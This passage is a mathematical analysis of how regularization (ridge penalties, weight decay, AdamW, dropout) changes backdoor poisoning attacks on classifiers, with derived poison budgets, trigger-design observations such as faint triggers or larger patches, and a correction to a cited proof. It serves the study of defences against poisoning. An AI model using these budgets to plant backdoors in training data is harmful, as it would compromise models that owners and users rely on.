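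Whether the half-way point is a fixed count or a fixed fraction depends on whether the training code averages or sums the loss. With an averaged loss and a fixed λ, the half-way poison fraction is λ/k, so doubling the dataset from 50,000 to 100,000 examples raises the half-way count from 500 to 1,000. With a summed loss, the penalty setting takes the place of nλ and does not grow with the data, so 500 poisoned examples still have half of their full influence after 50,000 clean examples are added.

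### Putting the clean examples back

The derivation assumed that the poisons are near-copies of one another and that the clean data has no influence near them. *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* offers some evidence for the first assumption, from an image network trained on CIFAR-10 with 1% poison. In the features just before the network's last layer, the average clean image of a non-target class lay 5.1 to 6.2 units from the centre of the target class. Adding the trigger reduced that distance to between 1.1 and 1.8. The spread of each class's images also fell, to 0.4 to 0.9 times its clean value.

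But that measurement comes from a network that had already learned the backdoor, after training had pulled the poisons together, so it provides little evidence about how the first few poisons begin to affect a network. It also counts against the second assumption, because the triggered images ended up right beside the clean images of the target class.

Hayase and Oh (2022), in *Few-shot Backdoor Attacks via Neural Tangent Kernels*, keep the clean data in the calculation. They derive the exact shift that one poison causes in kernel regression without a penalty. The same algebra works with a penalty and m copies of a poison $x_p$, and gives

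$$\Delta f(x_0) = \tilde k(x_0, x_p)\,\big(1 - f_{\text{clean}}(x_p)\big)\,\frac{m}{n\lambda + \tilde k(x_p, x_p)\, m}$$

Two things have changed. The shift now depends on the gap between the attacker's label, +1, and the score that a model trained only on the clean data would give the poison. If that model is confident that the poison belongs to class −1, the gap is close to 2. And the kernel has become a leftover similarity,

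$$\tilde k(x, x') = k(x, x') - \mathbf{k}_x^\top (K + n\lambda I)^{-1}\, \mathbf{k}_{x'}$$

where K holds the similarities among the clean examples and $\mathbf{k}_x$ those between x and each clean example. It measures what two inputs share beyond what the clean data already accounts for.

The dependence on m has the same form, but the half-way count is now nλ/k̃, which is higher because k̃ is smaller than k. If the clean data accounts for nine tenths of a poison's similarity to itself, then k̃ = 0.1, and at nλ = 500 the attacker needs 5,000 copies instead of the 500 given by the simpler formula.

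Without a penalty (λ = 0), the last factor is 1/k̃ for any number of copies, so a single poison gets full influence. Hayase and Oh optimised one poisoned image against kernel regression on a two-class problem, trucks against deer, and reached an attack success of 85.2% on test images. Their analysis explains why such attacks work best when the poison lies very close to a clean image but has a different label. Such a poison has a small k̃, so it is the kind that a ridge penalty holds back most. Even without the penalty, the result didn't carry over to a real network. When they added the same image to a network's training data, attack success was 11.0%, against 5.5% with no poison.

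### A model with two weights

The kernel formula gives the shift in the score. That shift changes the decision only if it is large enough to move the clean score across zero, and the penalty shrinks the clean score too. Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026), in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, solve a linear model that includes the penalty's effect on both the shift and the clean score.

In this model, the two classes are Gaussian clouds centred at +μ and −μ. The attacker picks examples from class −1 that make up a fraction φ of the whole training set, adds a trigger of strength α to each, and changes their labels to +1. The trigger points in a direction unrelated to the difference between the classes, which is realistic for a patch in the corner of an image. The classifier is linear, with a ridge penalty and no intercept (a constant added to every score).

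The calculation below covers the simplest case, with squared loss, noise of variance 1 in every direction, and so much data that sampling error disappears. As in Seddik and Seddik's model, S is the distance from each class centre to the midpoint between them. Under these assumptions, only two weights are nonzero: a class weight $w_c$ along the direction that separates the classes, and a trigger weight $w_t$ along the trigger.

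It helps to multiply every input by its label, so that a correct score is always positive. A clean example then sits at about S in the class direction and 0 in the trigger direction. A poisoned example sits at −S and α, because its label is wrong for its class. The squared loss asks for a score of 1 on all of them. Setting the derivative of the penalised loss to zero for each weight gives

$$(1 + \lambda + S^2)\, w_c = S\,(1 - 2\varphi + \varphi\alpha\, w_t)$$

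$$(1 + \lambda + \varphi\alpha^2)\, w_t = \varphi\alpha\,(1 + S\, w_c)$$

The second equation describes how the backdoor forms. The right side is the pull of the poison, which is proportional to 1 + S$w_c$, the gap between the target score of 1 and the score of −S$w_c$ that the class weight gives a poisoned image. The corrected kernel formula contains the same kind of gap. The left side is the resistance, to which the noise contributes 1, the penalty contributes λ, and the poison's own mass contributes φα².

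Solving the pair gives both weights in closed form:

$$w_c = \frac{S\,\big[(1-2\varphi)(1+\lambda) + \varphi(1-\varphi)\alpha^2\big]}{D}, \qquad w_t = \frac{\varphi\alpha\,\big[1+\lambda+2(1-\varphi)S^2\big]}{D}$$

$$D = (1+\lambda+S^2)(1+\lambda) + \varphi\,\big[1+\lambda+(1-\varphi)S^2\big]\,\alpha^2$$

Flynn and colleagues state the result in terms of two alignments. The benign (class) alignment, $Sw_c$, is the average score of a clean example from class +1. The trigger alignment, $w_t$, is how much the score rises per unit of trigger strength.

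### Uniform shrinkage cancels out

A triggered image from class −1 has an average score of α$w_t$ − S$w_c$, and noise spreads the scores around that average with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{w_c^2 + w_t^2}$. The attack succeeds when the score is positive. Writing r for the ratio $w_t/w_c$, and using the same trigger strength in training and testing,

$$\text{attack success} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\alpha w_t - S w_c}{\sqrt{w_c^2 + w_t^2}}\right) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\alpha r - S}{\sqrt{1+r^2}}\right)$$

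The common denominator D has dropped out. If a penalty made both weights a hundred times smaller, every score would be a hundred times smaller and every decision would stay the same. A penalty can weaken the backdoor only by shrinking the trigger weight more than the class weight. Clean accuracy depends on the same ratio:

$$\text{clean accuracy} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{S}{\sqrt{1+r^2}}\right)$$

For a given trigger, any two combinations of ridge penalty and poison that produce the same attack success also produce the same clean accuracy. An attacker who adds enough poison to offset a heavier penalty therefore gets the same model performance as before on both clean and triggered inputs.

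The ratio follows from the closed forms:

$$r = \frac{\varphi\alpha\,\big[1+\lambda+2(1-\varphi)S^2\big]}{S\,\big[(1-2\varphi)(1+\lambda)+\varphi(1-\varphi)\alpha^2\big]}$$

The ratio falls as λ rises if φα² is smaller than 2(1 − 2φ)S². When the training trigger is strong enough to reverse this inequality, a heavier penalty raises the ratio.

### A worked budget

The values in the table come from the formulas, not from an experiment. They assume S = 2, a trigger of strength 5 in both training and testing, and 5% poison, except in the last column, which gives the poison fraction needed for 70% attack success at each penalty. Without poison, this classifier would have a clean accuracy of 97.7%, and the trigger would not raise the error rate above the ordinary 2.3%.

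| λ | Class weight | Trigger weight | Ratio r | Attack success at 5% poison | Clean accuracy at 5% poison | Poison fraction for 70% success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.380 | 0.195 | 0.51 | 70% | 96.2% | 5.1% |
| 1 | 0.310 | 0.125 | 0.40 | 50% | 96.8% | 7.6% |
| 10 | 0.121 | 0.025 | 0.21 | 18% | 97.5% | 12.7% |
| 100 | 0.017 | 0.0025 | 0.15 | 11% | 97.6% | 14.4% |
| No limit | → 0 | → 0 | 0.14 | 10% | 97.6% | 14.7% |

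An independent result from Seddik and Seddik provides a check on the first row. They solved a linear classifier without a penalty in the limit of scarce poison and a strong trigger. They count poison as a share of the attacked class, so 5% of all the data is 10% in their terms, and their formula gives Φ(0.5), or 69%.

At λ = 1 the trigger adds 5 × 0.125 ≈ 0.62 to the score of a triggered image and the class weight subtracts 2 × 0.310 ≈ 0.62, so the two cancel and half of the attacks succeed. At λ = 10 the class weight is about a third of its unpenalised size, and the trigger weight is about an eighth. The trigger weight falls faster for two reasons. First, without the penalty, the class direction has a resistance of 1 + S² = 5 and the trigger direction has only 1 + φα² = 2.25, so adding 10 to both shrinks the trigger weight by a larger factor. Second, the gap that determines the trigger weight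 narrows from 1.76 to 1.24, because a smaller class weight leaves the poisoned images less badly misclassified.

The last row is the most informative for an attacker. As λ grows without limit, both weights shrink towards zero, but their ratio approaches φα/((1 − 2φ)S). The classifier then only compares each input with the average of the labelled training inputs. The trigger is part of that average, so no penalty can remove it. At 5% poison, attack success approaches about 10%, four times the rate without a backdoor.

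The number of poisoned examples needed therefore has an upper limit. Poisoning about 13% of the data restores 70% success at λ = 10, and about 15% is enough at any λ. In a training set of 50,000, the number needed rises from roughly 2,500 to 7,300. This is a real burden, since all of the poison comes from one class and 15% of the data is nearly a third of that class, but it is less than a threefold increase even with an infinitely strong penalty.

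### Why one budget keeps growing and the other stops

When poison is scarce and the trigger is strong, the linear model's attack success simplifies to

$$\text{attack success} \approx \Phi\!\left(-S + \frac{1+\lambda+2S^2}{S}\cdot\frac{\varphi\alpha^2}{1+\lambda+\varphi\alpha^2}\right)$$

At λ = 0 this formula reduces to Seddik and Seddik's, and in the worked example it stays within four points of the exact values. Multiplying the top and bottom of its last factor by n gives mα²/(n(1 + λ) + mα²). This is the kernel model's gain, km/(nλ + km), with k = α² and the noise variance added to λ. When λ is large, this factor falls like 1/λ, as the kernel gain does.

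The first factor, which has no counterpart in the kernel formula, is the gap that drives the trigger weight, divided by the class weight. For heavy penalties it grows in proportion to λ, while the second factor falls at the same rate, so their product approaches φα²/S. The kernel formula gives the amount of poison needed to move the score by a fixed amount, which grows without limit as λ increases because each poisoned example has less effect on the score. To change a classifier's prediction, the poison only has to outweigh the class evidence, which also shrinks as λ increases.

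The same thing happens in the kernel model when the comparison includes a class's score. If we treat a class as 5,000 near-identical examples with k = 1, and an attack needs half as much influence as that class has, then the attack needs 2,500 × nλ/(nλ + 2,500) poisoned examples.

| nλ | Poisons for half of full influence | Poisons for half of the class's influence |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 49 |
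| 500 | 500 | 417 |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 1,667 |
| 50,000 | 50,000 | 2,381 |
| No limit | No limit | 2,500 |

The two columns agree while the penalty is light, because the class keeps nearly all of its influence and the score to beat barely changes. In that range, doubling λ doubles the number of poisoned examples needed. The columns diverge once nλ approaches the size of the class. Beyond that point, the penalty also shrinks the class's influence, and the number needed approaches a fixed share of the class size.

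When a system compares its score with a fixed threshold, the number of poisoned examples an attacker needs grows with λ without limit. For example, a fraud detector may block a payment only when its score passes a set value. A larger ridge penalty shrinks the scores but not the threshold, so an attacker who wants to push a score over the threshold has to make up for all of the shrinkage.

### Faint triggers pay more

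The threefold limit is specific to the trigger in this example. Flynn and colleagues also solve the case where the data varies by different amounts in different directions. If the variance along the trigger is s², the resistance to the trigger weight becomes s² + λ + φα². They prove that the most effective trigger of a given strength points in the direction where the data varies least. The black corner of a handwritten digit image is nearly such a direction.

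Suppose the variance along the trigger is 0.1 and everything else is as before. A trigger of strength 1.6 now stands out from the noise as clearly as a trigger of strength 5 did. Without a penalty, 5% poison still gives 70% attack success. With λ = 1, success drops to 7%, compared with 50% in the first example. As the penalty grows without limit, success falls to 2.7%, barely above the ordinary error rate. Restoring 70% success takes about 26% poison at λ = 1 and about 40% in the limit, which is four fifths of the attacked class.

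A ridge penalty of λ = 1 adds 1 to the effective variance in every direction, which doubles a variance of 1 but multiplies a variance of 0.1 by eleven. An attacker can use a faint trigger in a direction where the data hardly varies, but the penalty also weakens the backdoor most there. This is consistent with Cinà and colleagues' results for ridge classifiers, where a heavy penalty almost removed the backdoor on MNIST but not on the CIFAR-10 features, whose values vary between images anyway. The two tests differ in other ways too, so the match is only suggestive.

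### When some of the score does not shrink

The cancellation requires every part of the score to shrink together, but the intercept usually doesn't shrink because ridge software normally leaves it out of the penalty. In the worked example, the attacker has changed 5% of all labels from −1 to +1, so 55% of the training labels are now +1, the attacker's class. Because of this imbalance, the intercept shifts every score slightly towards +1. The shift is small next to the weights under a light penalty, but a heavy penalty shrinks the weights and leaves the shift in place.

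Solving the example again with an unpenalised intercept gives an attack success of 72% at λ = 0 and 40% at λ = 10, compared with 18% at λ = 10 without an intercept. Clean accuracy at λ = 10 is 94%, down from 97.5%. Attack success is lowest, at about 38%, for λ between 6 and 7. By λ = 100 the classifier assigns practically every input to the attacker's class, and an owner who checked clean accuracy would reject it. A penalty that seems strong can therefore give much less protection when the attack also unbalances the labels.

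Both models also leave out sampling noise, which matters in small datasets. The linear calculation assumes unlimited data, so weights in irrelevant directions are exactly zero. Flynn and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment had about 9,600 training images for 3,072 pixel values, and they estimated that sampling noise made up about 20% of the variance in the classifier's scores. A ridge penalty shrinks that noise along with the trigger weight, and Granziol and Flynn found that attack success can then rise with λ even while the trigger weight falls.

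## When does more weight decay make a backdoor easier to learn?

In Granziol and Flynn's theory, a ridge penalty helps the attacker when it shrinks sampling noise more than the trigger's influence. They conclude that more regularization tends to raise attack success in a realistic range of settings, and they say their CIFAR-10 runs, where lower weight decay weakened the backdoor, agree with the theory. This agreement may be a coincidence, because the theory describes ridge regression, whereas weight decay in a network with normalization layers mostly changes the size of the training steps.

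### A regression where only the trigger carries information

The model has n training inputs, each made of p independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. Half of the labels are +1 and half are −1, independent of the inputs, so a classifier trained on clean data can only guess. The attacker poisons a fraction φ of the training set as in the two-weight model, and ridge regression without an intercept then fits the labels. Attack success is the probability that a new triggered input scores above 0, which is 50% before poisoning.

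In a triggered input, the trigger adds α times the trigger weight to the score, and this amount is the average score μ. The rest of the input adds noise, because a regression on finite data also puts small random weights on all the other directions. The standard deviation of the score, σ, equals the length of the weight vector, and attack success is Φ(μ/σ).

The amount of noise depends on c = p/n, the number of input dimensions per training example. The true variance is 1 in every direction, but the variance s measured in a finite sample differs between directions. For large p and n it ranges from (1 − √c)² to (1 + √c)², which at c = 0.5 means from 0.09 to 2.9. Regression without a penalty divides by s, so it magnifies accidental correlations in the directions where the sample happened to vary little. Ridge regression divides by s + λ, which evens out the directions. When there are few poisons,

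$$\mu \approx \alpha^2\varphi \left\langle \frac{s}{s+\lambda} \right\rangle, \qquad \sigma^2 \approx c \left\langle \frac{s}{(s+\lambda)^2} \right\rangle$$

where the angle brackets stand for an average over all directions. Without a penalty the first average is 1 and the second is 1/(1 − c). Under a very heavy penalty they are 1/λ and 1/λ². The ratio that determines attack success therefore changes as follows:

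$$\frac{\mu}{\sigma}: \qquad \alpha^2\varphi\,\sqrt{\frac{1-c}{c}} \;\;(\lambda = 0) \qquad \longrightarrow \qquad \frac{\alpha^2\varphi}{\sqrt{c}} \;\;(\lambda \to \infty)$$

Granziol and Flynn prove that the trigger weight falls steadily as the penalty λ grows. But the noise falls faster, so a triggered input is more likely to be classified as the attacker wants.

Granziol and Flynn write that attack success does not always move in one direction as λ grows. They state the upward trend only for a range they call reasonable, with about 1% poison and c ≈ 0.013, which matches MNIST's 784 pixels and 60,000 images. But their formulas imply that success rises with λ at every c, φ and α. The squared first average divided by the second never falls as λ grows, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and the full formula for many poisons adds only a factor that moves the same way. This fits the two-weight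 model, where a heavier penalty weakens the trigger relative to the class only if φα² < 2(1 − 2φ)S². With no class signal, S is 0 and this condition cannot hold.

### The printed mean is twice too large

In the 2025 text, the average score of a triggered input without a penalty is

$$\mu_0 = \frac{2\alpha^2\varphi}{1+\alpha^2\varphi}$$

As the trigger gets stronger, this approaches 2. But the poisoned examples all have the label 1, so least squares would not give them an average score of 2. Solving the regression directly for unlimited data gives the same expression without the 2.

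The error in Granziol and Flynn's proof comes from dropping the original labels from an average. They write the labels as the original labels plus a correction of 2 for each poisoned example, then drop the original labels, arguing that these are balanced and cancel. They would cancel if no input carried a trigger, but the poisoned examples all had the original label −1 and all carry the trigger, so the dropped labels offset half of what the correction adds.

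The error doubles μ at every λ, so it inflates the predicted attack success but doesn't change the direction of the penalty's effect. With α = 3, 1% poison, c = 0.013 and no penalty, the predicted success is 92% with the printed mean and 76% with the corrected one. All values below use the corrected mean.

### How much does the attacker gain?

At MNIST's proportions, more weight decay makes a backdoor only slightly easier to learn. When there are few poisons, going from no penalty to a very heavy one multiplies μ/σ by 1/√(1 − c), a gain of 0.7% at c = 0.013. In the example with α = 3 and 1% poison, the full formulas give a rise in attack success from 76% to 78%. Part of this rise comes from a second effect, in which the poisoned inputs add variance along the trigger and regression without a penalty shrinks the trigger weight in response.

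A ridge penalty helps the attacker more when data is scarcer relative to the number of dimensions. At c = 0.013, an attacker with α = 3 who wants 75% success needs 0.96% poison without a penalty and 0.88% under a very heavy one. At c = 0.5, the heavy penalty cuts the required poison from 20% to 5.4%, a factor of almost four, but these are not the conditions that Granziol and Flynn single out as realistic.

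### Putting the classes back

A classifier that can only guess on clean data is not one that anybody would deploy. The equations of Flynn and colleagues also cover limited data, so they can show how far the attacker's advantage survives once there is a class signal. Under the assumptions of the two-weight model, but with limited data, the class weight $w_c$ and the trigger weight $w_t$ stay the same on average, apart from a rescaling of λ. What changes is the spread of the scores. Without a penalty (and with c below 1) it becomes

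$$\sigma^2 = \frac{w_c^2 + w_t^2 + cE}{1-c}$$

where E is the average squared gap between the target score of 1 and the mean score of each group of training examples. In the limit of a very heavy penalty, attack success is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\varphi\alpha^2 - (1-2\varphi)S^2}{\sqrt{(1-2\varphi)^2S^2 + \varphi^2\alpha^2 + c}}\right)$$

The table gives attack success with no penalty and with a very heavy one, for a trigger of strength 5 and a poisoning rate of 5%. These values are calculated from the formulas, not measured in an experiment.

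| Class distance S | Best clean accuracy | c near 0 | c = 0.5 | c = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 100% → 100% | 71% → 95% | 57% → 90% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 88% → 98% | 69% → 88% | 57% → 83% |
| 1 | 84% | 76% → 65% | 65% → 62% | 56% → 60% |
| 2 | 97.7% | 70% → 10% | 63% → 11% | 55% → 13% |

With S = 1 and the same trigger and poison fraction, the penalty weakens the backdoor when data is plentiful and strengthens it when data is scarcer (c = 0.9). Sampling noise pulls every success rate in the unpenalised model towards 50%. A heavy penalty removes much of this noise, and the outcome then depends on whether the trigger outweighs the class evidence, that is, whether φα² exceeds (1 − 2φ)S².

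An accurate classifier is closer to the bottom row, where the penalty helps the defender whatever the amount of data. Even when a classifier separates its classes well, however, the penalty can help the attacker if the trigger is strong and there is too little data. With the trigger strength doubled to 10 at S = 2 and c = 0.9, a heavy penalty raises attack success from 68% to 75%. A weak trigger cannot cause this reversal.

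### The CIFAR-10 runs

Granziol and Flynn trained a 110-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 for 210 epochs. They used stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which updated the weights after each batch of 128 images, and cut the learning rate tenfold every 70 epochs. Weight decay was 0.0005 unless they were varying it. They varied the learning rate and weight decay in a grid of 24 runs, each of which took about 42 minutes.

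They report in a single sentence that, at normal learning rates and low poison fractions, lower weight decay also reduces attack success. The text gives no success rates for the individual decay settings, so it doesn't show how large the effect is. The 24 runs cover two factors, so each combination probably got a single run. A single run is less reliable at low poison fractions, where attack success changes steeply with the poison fraction and two runs with different random seeds can give very different results.

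They do print figures for the learning rate, at two values:

| Poison fraction | Attack success, learning rate 0.01 | Attack success, learning rate 0.03 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.38% | 77.24% |
| 0.3% | 70.54% | 90.24% |
| 1% | 90.22% | 95.38% |
| 10% | 97.94% | 98.64% |

Tripling the learning rate makes the rise start at a much smaller number of poisoned images and barely changes the plateau. Clean accuracy also improved, from about 85% to 89%, so the models trained at the lower rate seem to have learned less overall, not just less of the backdoor. Measuring the effect of weight decay therefore requires holding the learning rate fixed, and even that may not be enough.

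The ridge theory explains these runs poorly. With CIFAR-10's 3,072 pixel values and 50,000 training images, c is about 0.06, and when there are few poisons the largest possible gain in μ/σ is about 3%. An effect of that size would hardly show in single runs. The network is also far from linear. In Seddik and Seddik's experiments on synthetic data, with 1% poison and a trigger of strength 5, attack success was 70% for a neuron that adapts its features to the data and 33% for a linear model, although both had 93% clean accuracy. At the faintest trigger strength the linear model did as well or slightly better, although their paper describes the gap as uniform. Adapting features can therefore more than double attack success, a much larger effect than the ridge theory predicts for CIFAR-10.

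*Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* (Granziol, 2026), a later paper by one of the same authors, reports the opposite effect. It found that regularization and data augmentation together suppress poisoning in linear models and convolutional networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The two results are compatible because the regularizer in the later paper does not shrink the weights directly. It penalises the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which makes the model less sensitive to input changes.

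### Weight decay behind a normalization layer

Most image networks place a normalization layer after each layer of weights. Batch normalization, the most common kind, rescales each channel's output to a standard mean and variance over the current batch of images, which cancels the overall scale of the weights before it. *Four Things Everyone Should Know to Improve Batch Normalization* (2019) remarks that it may seem paradoxical that weight decay does anything in such a network.

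It does something because the length of the weight vector controls how far each training step turns it. Since the loss is the same at w and at 2w, it must change half as fast per unit of distance at 2w. In general the gradient shrinks in proportion to 1/‖w‖. Write η for the learning rate and G for the size of the gradient when the weights have length 1. A step then has length ηG/‖w‖, and relative to the weights themselves that is

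$$\text{angle turned per step} \approx \frac{\eta\, G}{\lVert w \rVert^2}$$

So only η/‖w‖² matters, which *L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization* (2017) calls the effective learning rate. At a fixed η, weights with a smaller norm change direction faster.

Without weight decay, the weights keep growing. Rescaling w doesn't change the network's output, so the gradient is perpendicular to w and each step increases ‖w‖² by η²G²/‖w‖². This growth lowers the effective learning rate. *Three Mechanisms of Weight Decay Regularization* (2018) found that the effective learning rate fell by a factor of 10 over the first 50 epochs without decay, but stayed roughly constant within each stage of the learning-rate schedule with decay.

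Weight decay with a setting d, such as 0.0005, multiplies the weights by 1 − ηd at each step, which takes about 2ηd‖w‖² off the squared length. The length settles where growth and decay are equal:

$$\frac{\eta^2G^2}{\lVert w\rVert^2} = 2\eta d\,\lVert w\rVert^2 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \text{angle turned per step} = \sqrt{2\eta d}$$

*Online Normalization for Training Neural Networks* (2019) gives the same expression. It does not depend on the size of the gradient, and it contains the learning rate η and the decay d only as a product, so tripling the decay has the same effect on the angle the weights turn per step as tripling the learning rate. At η = 0.1 and d = 0.0005, that angle is 0.01 radians, or a little over half a degree.

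Faster turning of the weights is a more plausible reason for the CIFAR-10 result than the noise argument. Tripling the learning rate at 0.1% poison raised attack success from 2% to 77%. If more decay also makes the weights turn faster, it should raise attack success in the same region of the curve, and less decay should lower it, as Granziol and Flynn observed. Decay should matter less than the learning rate, though, because it takes many epochs to have its full effect. With plain gradient descent, a learning rate of 0.01 and a decay of 0.0005, the weights need about 50,000 steps, or 128 epochs, to get most of the way to the balance point (momentum shortens this). The CIFAR-10 schedule lowers the learning rate after 70 epochs, so for much of such a run the decay has not yet had its full effect.

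Other work supports the equivalence for clean accuracy. *Three Mechanisms of Weight Decay Regularization* found that copying the effective learning rate of a run with decay reproduces nearly all the benefit of decay. *Rotational Equilibrium* (2023) cites a proof by Li and Arora that, for weights of this kind under gradient descent with momentum, an exponentially growing learning rate can replace weight decay. *Online Normalization for Training Neural Networks* concludes that weight decay has no regularizing effect in normalized networks and only corrects for the growth of the weights. None of these papers used poisoned training data, so applying their results to backdoors is an inference.

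### The parts of a network where decay still acts like ridge

The argument fails for weights with no normalization layer after them. The most important of these are in the final layer, which turns features into class scores. *Three Mechanisms of Weight Decay Regularization* notes that when every other layer has batch normalization, weight decay constrains only the final layer. *FixNorm* (2021) reports that switching decay on or off for the final layer alone clearly changes accuracy, and concludes that how weight decay works is still not fully understood.

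The final layer converts a trigger feature into a higher score for the attacker's class. More weight decay on that layer should act like the ridge penalty in the linear models, with the same dependence on class signal and trigger strength. But the earlier layers can compensate by learning a feature that separates triggered images more cleanly, which is impossible in a model with fixed features.

Normalization layers also have a scale and a bias for each channel. *Four Things Everyone Should Know to Improve Batch Normalization* reports that decay on these parameters helps accuracy only in some architectures, such as ResNets, and only when the model already overfits. A channel that responds only to the trigger has its own scale, so decay on that scale could weaken the backdoor directly. Many training recipes exclude these parameters from decay, and studies are hard to compare when one of them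 does not record this choice.

Heavier weight decay therefore makes two changes that may have opposite effects on a backdoor. It makes the weights in normalized layers change direction faster, which seems to help a backdoor form when few training examples are poisoned. It also puts a stronger ridge penalty on the final layer, which hinders the backdoor in most linear settings.

### AdamW

The Adam optimizer divides each weight's step by the typical size of that weight's recent gradients. If the ridge term is part of the gradient, Adam divides that term as well. Loshchilov and Hutter proposed AdamW in 2017, and it has become a standard choice for training large models. AdamW instead takes the Adam step on the loss alone and then shrinks every weight by the same factor. This is called decoupled weight decay.

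The two versions settle at different weights. Let ḡ be the average gradient of the loss on a weight w, and v its typical size. Under AdamW the weight stops moving when ḡ/v cancels the decay dw, or

$$\bar g + (d\,v)\,w = 0$$

At AdamW's resting point, weight decay acts on each weight like a ridge penalty of strength dv, so a weight with small typical gradients is penalised less. For example, a weight that reads a pixel in the black corner of a digit image has a nonzero gradient only on poisoned images. When poison is scarce, its typical gradient is therefore small, and AdamW penalises it less than the weights that read ordinary pixels. By this argument, AdamW's decay should weaken a rare trigger less than a ridge penalty of the same average strength would. Adam with the ridge term inside the gradient does not have this effect, since its resting point is the ordinary ridge solution.

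The discount applies to weights without normalization. For weights followed by a normalization layer, the length of AdamW's steps barely depends on the size of the gradient, and the weights again turn by an angle of √(2ηd) per step when growth and decay balance. The angle therefore depends on the product of the learning rate and the decay, as it does for plain gradient descent. Both claims follow from the update rules and still need to be tested in a poisoning experiment.

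### Few controlled sweeps

Sweeps of weight decay on poisoned image networks are hard to find. The benchmark runs behind the CIFAR-10 patch curve all used a decay of 0.0005. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2023) note in *Mithridates* that the efficacy of many attacks depends heavily on the target model's configuration and training hyperparameters. This is a reason to run such sweeps, but it does not isolate the effect of decay. Granziol and Flynn's grid is still the closest to a direct test.

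A better test would change the decay and adjust the learning rate to keep their product constant. Once the normalized layers reached the balance point, they would turn at about the same speed in every run, and any remaining effect would come from the final layer and the normalization parameters. A second set of runs with a fixed learning rate would show the combined effect a practitioner would get from changing only the decay. Both sets would need several seeds and poison fractions from about 0.1% to 1%, because above that range the CIFAR-10 curves are too close to their plateau to show much.

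Weight decay can also be applied later, when an owner fine-tunes a possibly backdoored model on a small set of trusted images. *Pick your Poison* (2023) includes fine-tuning with weight decay among the defences it surveys. Owners hope that clean data does nothing to maintain the trigger weights, so that decay gradually removes them, but this is very slow at ordinary settings. If the owner has 2,500 trusted images and trains in batches of 128 with a learning rate of 0.01 and a decay of 0.0005, a weight that gets no other updates shrinks by a factor of 0.999995 per step. It takes about 139,000 steps to halve, or nearly 7,000 passes through the trusted images. Momentum of 0.9 would reduce this to roughly 700 passes, which is still far more fine-tuning than anyone normally does.

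The same rate applies behind a normalization layer. Decay shrinks the useful and useless parts of the weights together, but the clean gradient restores only the useful part, so the trigger's share falls by the same tiny factor at each step. A quick repair has to come from clean gradients that happen to turn the weights away from the trigger, which depends much more on the learning rate than on the decay. *Defending Against Weight-Poisoning Backdoor Attacks for Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2024) reports a result that fits this. It studied language models that already contained a backdoor before the victim fine-tuned them, and concluded that hyperparameters other than the learning rate might have no pronounced effect on attack success.

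### Which sign to expect

Whether more weight decay makes a backdoor easier or harder to learn depends on the model type, the trigger's strength relative to the class signal, and whether the learning rate changes with the decay.

| Conditions | Attack success under more decay | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model, well-separated classes, faint or scarce trigger | Falls | Formulas, and experiments with linear classifiers |
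| Linear model, trigger outweighs the class evidence | Usually rises, most when there are few examples per input dimension | Formulas of Granziol and Flynn and Flynn and colleagues |
| Normalized network, fixed learning rate, light poisoning | Rises | One sentence on CIFAR-10 by Granziol and Flynn, and the effective learning rate |
| Normalized network, learning rate lowered to keep ηd constant | Small change, probably a fall through the final layer | Derivation, no experiment |
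| Network without normalization, plain gradient descent | Probably as for linear models | Derivation, no experiment |
| Any of these networks under heavy poisoning | Hardly moves | The learning-rate runs, where 10% poison gave about 98% success at both settings |

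## What does dropout do to a trigger?

In linear regression, dropout is a ridge penalty whose strength differs between weights, whereas a plain ridge penalty is equally strong for all of them. Wager, Wang and Liang (2013), in *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization*, show that dropout penalises each weight in proportion to the sum of its feature's squared values over the training data. For a trigger pixel that is zero in every clean image, this sum is very small when few training images are poisoned, so dropout penalises the pixel's weight very little.

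### From random deletion to a penalty

Write q for the probability that an input stays on, which is 1 minus the dropout probability. Because dropout divides the surviving inputs by q, a feature keeps its average value x but gains random noise with variance x²(1 − q)/q. In a linear model this noise passes into the output, and under the squared loss, noise with mean zero raises the expected loss by exactly its variance. Summed over the training set, the expected loss is

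$$\sum_i (y_i - w^\top x_i)^2 \;+\; \frac{1-q}{q}\sum_j w_j^2 \sum_i x_{ij}^2$$

The first term is the ordinary loss and the second is the penalty. The factor (1 − q)/q is 1 at q = 0.5 and 0.25 at q = 0.8. The labels do not appear in the penalty, so dropout penalises a trigger weight equally whether the attacker's labels are right or wrong.

### A trigger of k pixels

Suppose the trigger sets k pixels to the value a in m poisoned images, all labelled +1. The same pixels are zero in every clean image. Ignore all other features for now. By symmetry the k pixels get equal weights w, so the output on a triggered image is kaw, and training minimises

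$$m\,(1 - kaw)^2 + \frac{1-q}{q}\, m\,k\,a^2 w^2$$

Both terms contain m. Each extra poisoned image strengthens the pull towards an output of 1 and raises the penalty in the same proportion, so the number of poisons cancels. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\text{output under dropout} = \frac{k}{k + (1-q)/q}$$

The brightness a also cancels. Ridge regression instead gives mα²/(mα² + nλ), where α² = ka² is the squared trigger strength. This is the same formula as in the kernel model, and it does depend on the number of poisons. The table compares dropout and ridge regression for a = 1, q = 0.5 and nλ = 500 (50,000 images with λ = 0.01).

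| Poisoned images | Ridge, 1 pixel | Ridge, 3 × 3 patch | Dropout, 1 pixel | Dropout, 3 × 3 patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.09 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 500 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 5,000 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

In the one-pixel case, the weight has no effect in the half of training passes where dropout removes the pixel. In the other half, the pixel's value is 2a, and the best weight makes the output exactly 1. At test time the pixel has its normal value a, so the output is only 0.5. With nine pixels, about half usually survive, so one set of weights gives roughly the right output in most passes.

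In this model, dropout lowers the plateau for tiny triggers but leaves the poison budget unchanged. An attacker can avoid the lower plateau with a slightly larger patch. On a colour image, a 3 × 3 patch changes 27 input values, which raises the output to 0.96 if dropout acts on each colour value separately.

### What the example leaves out

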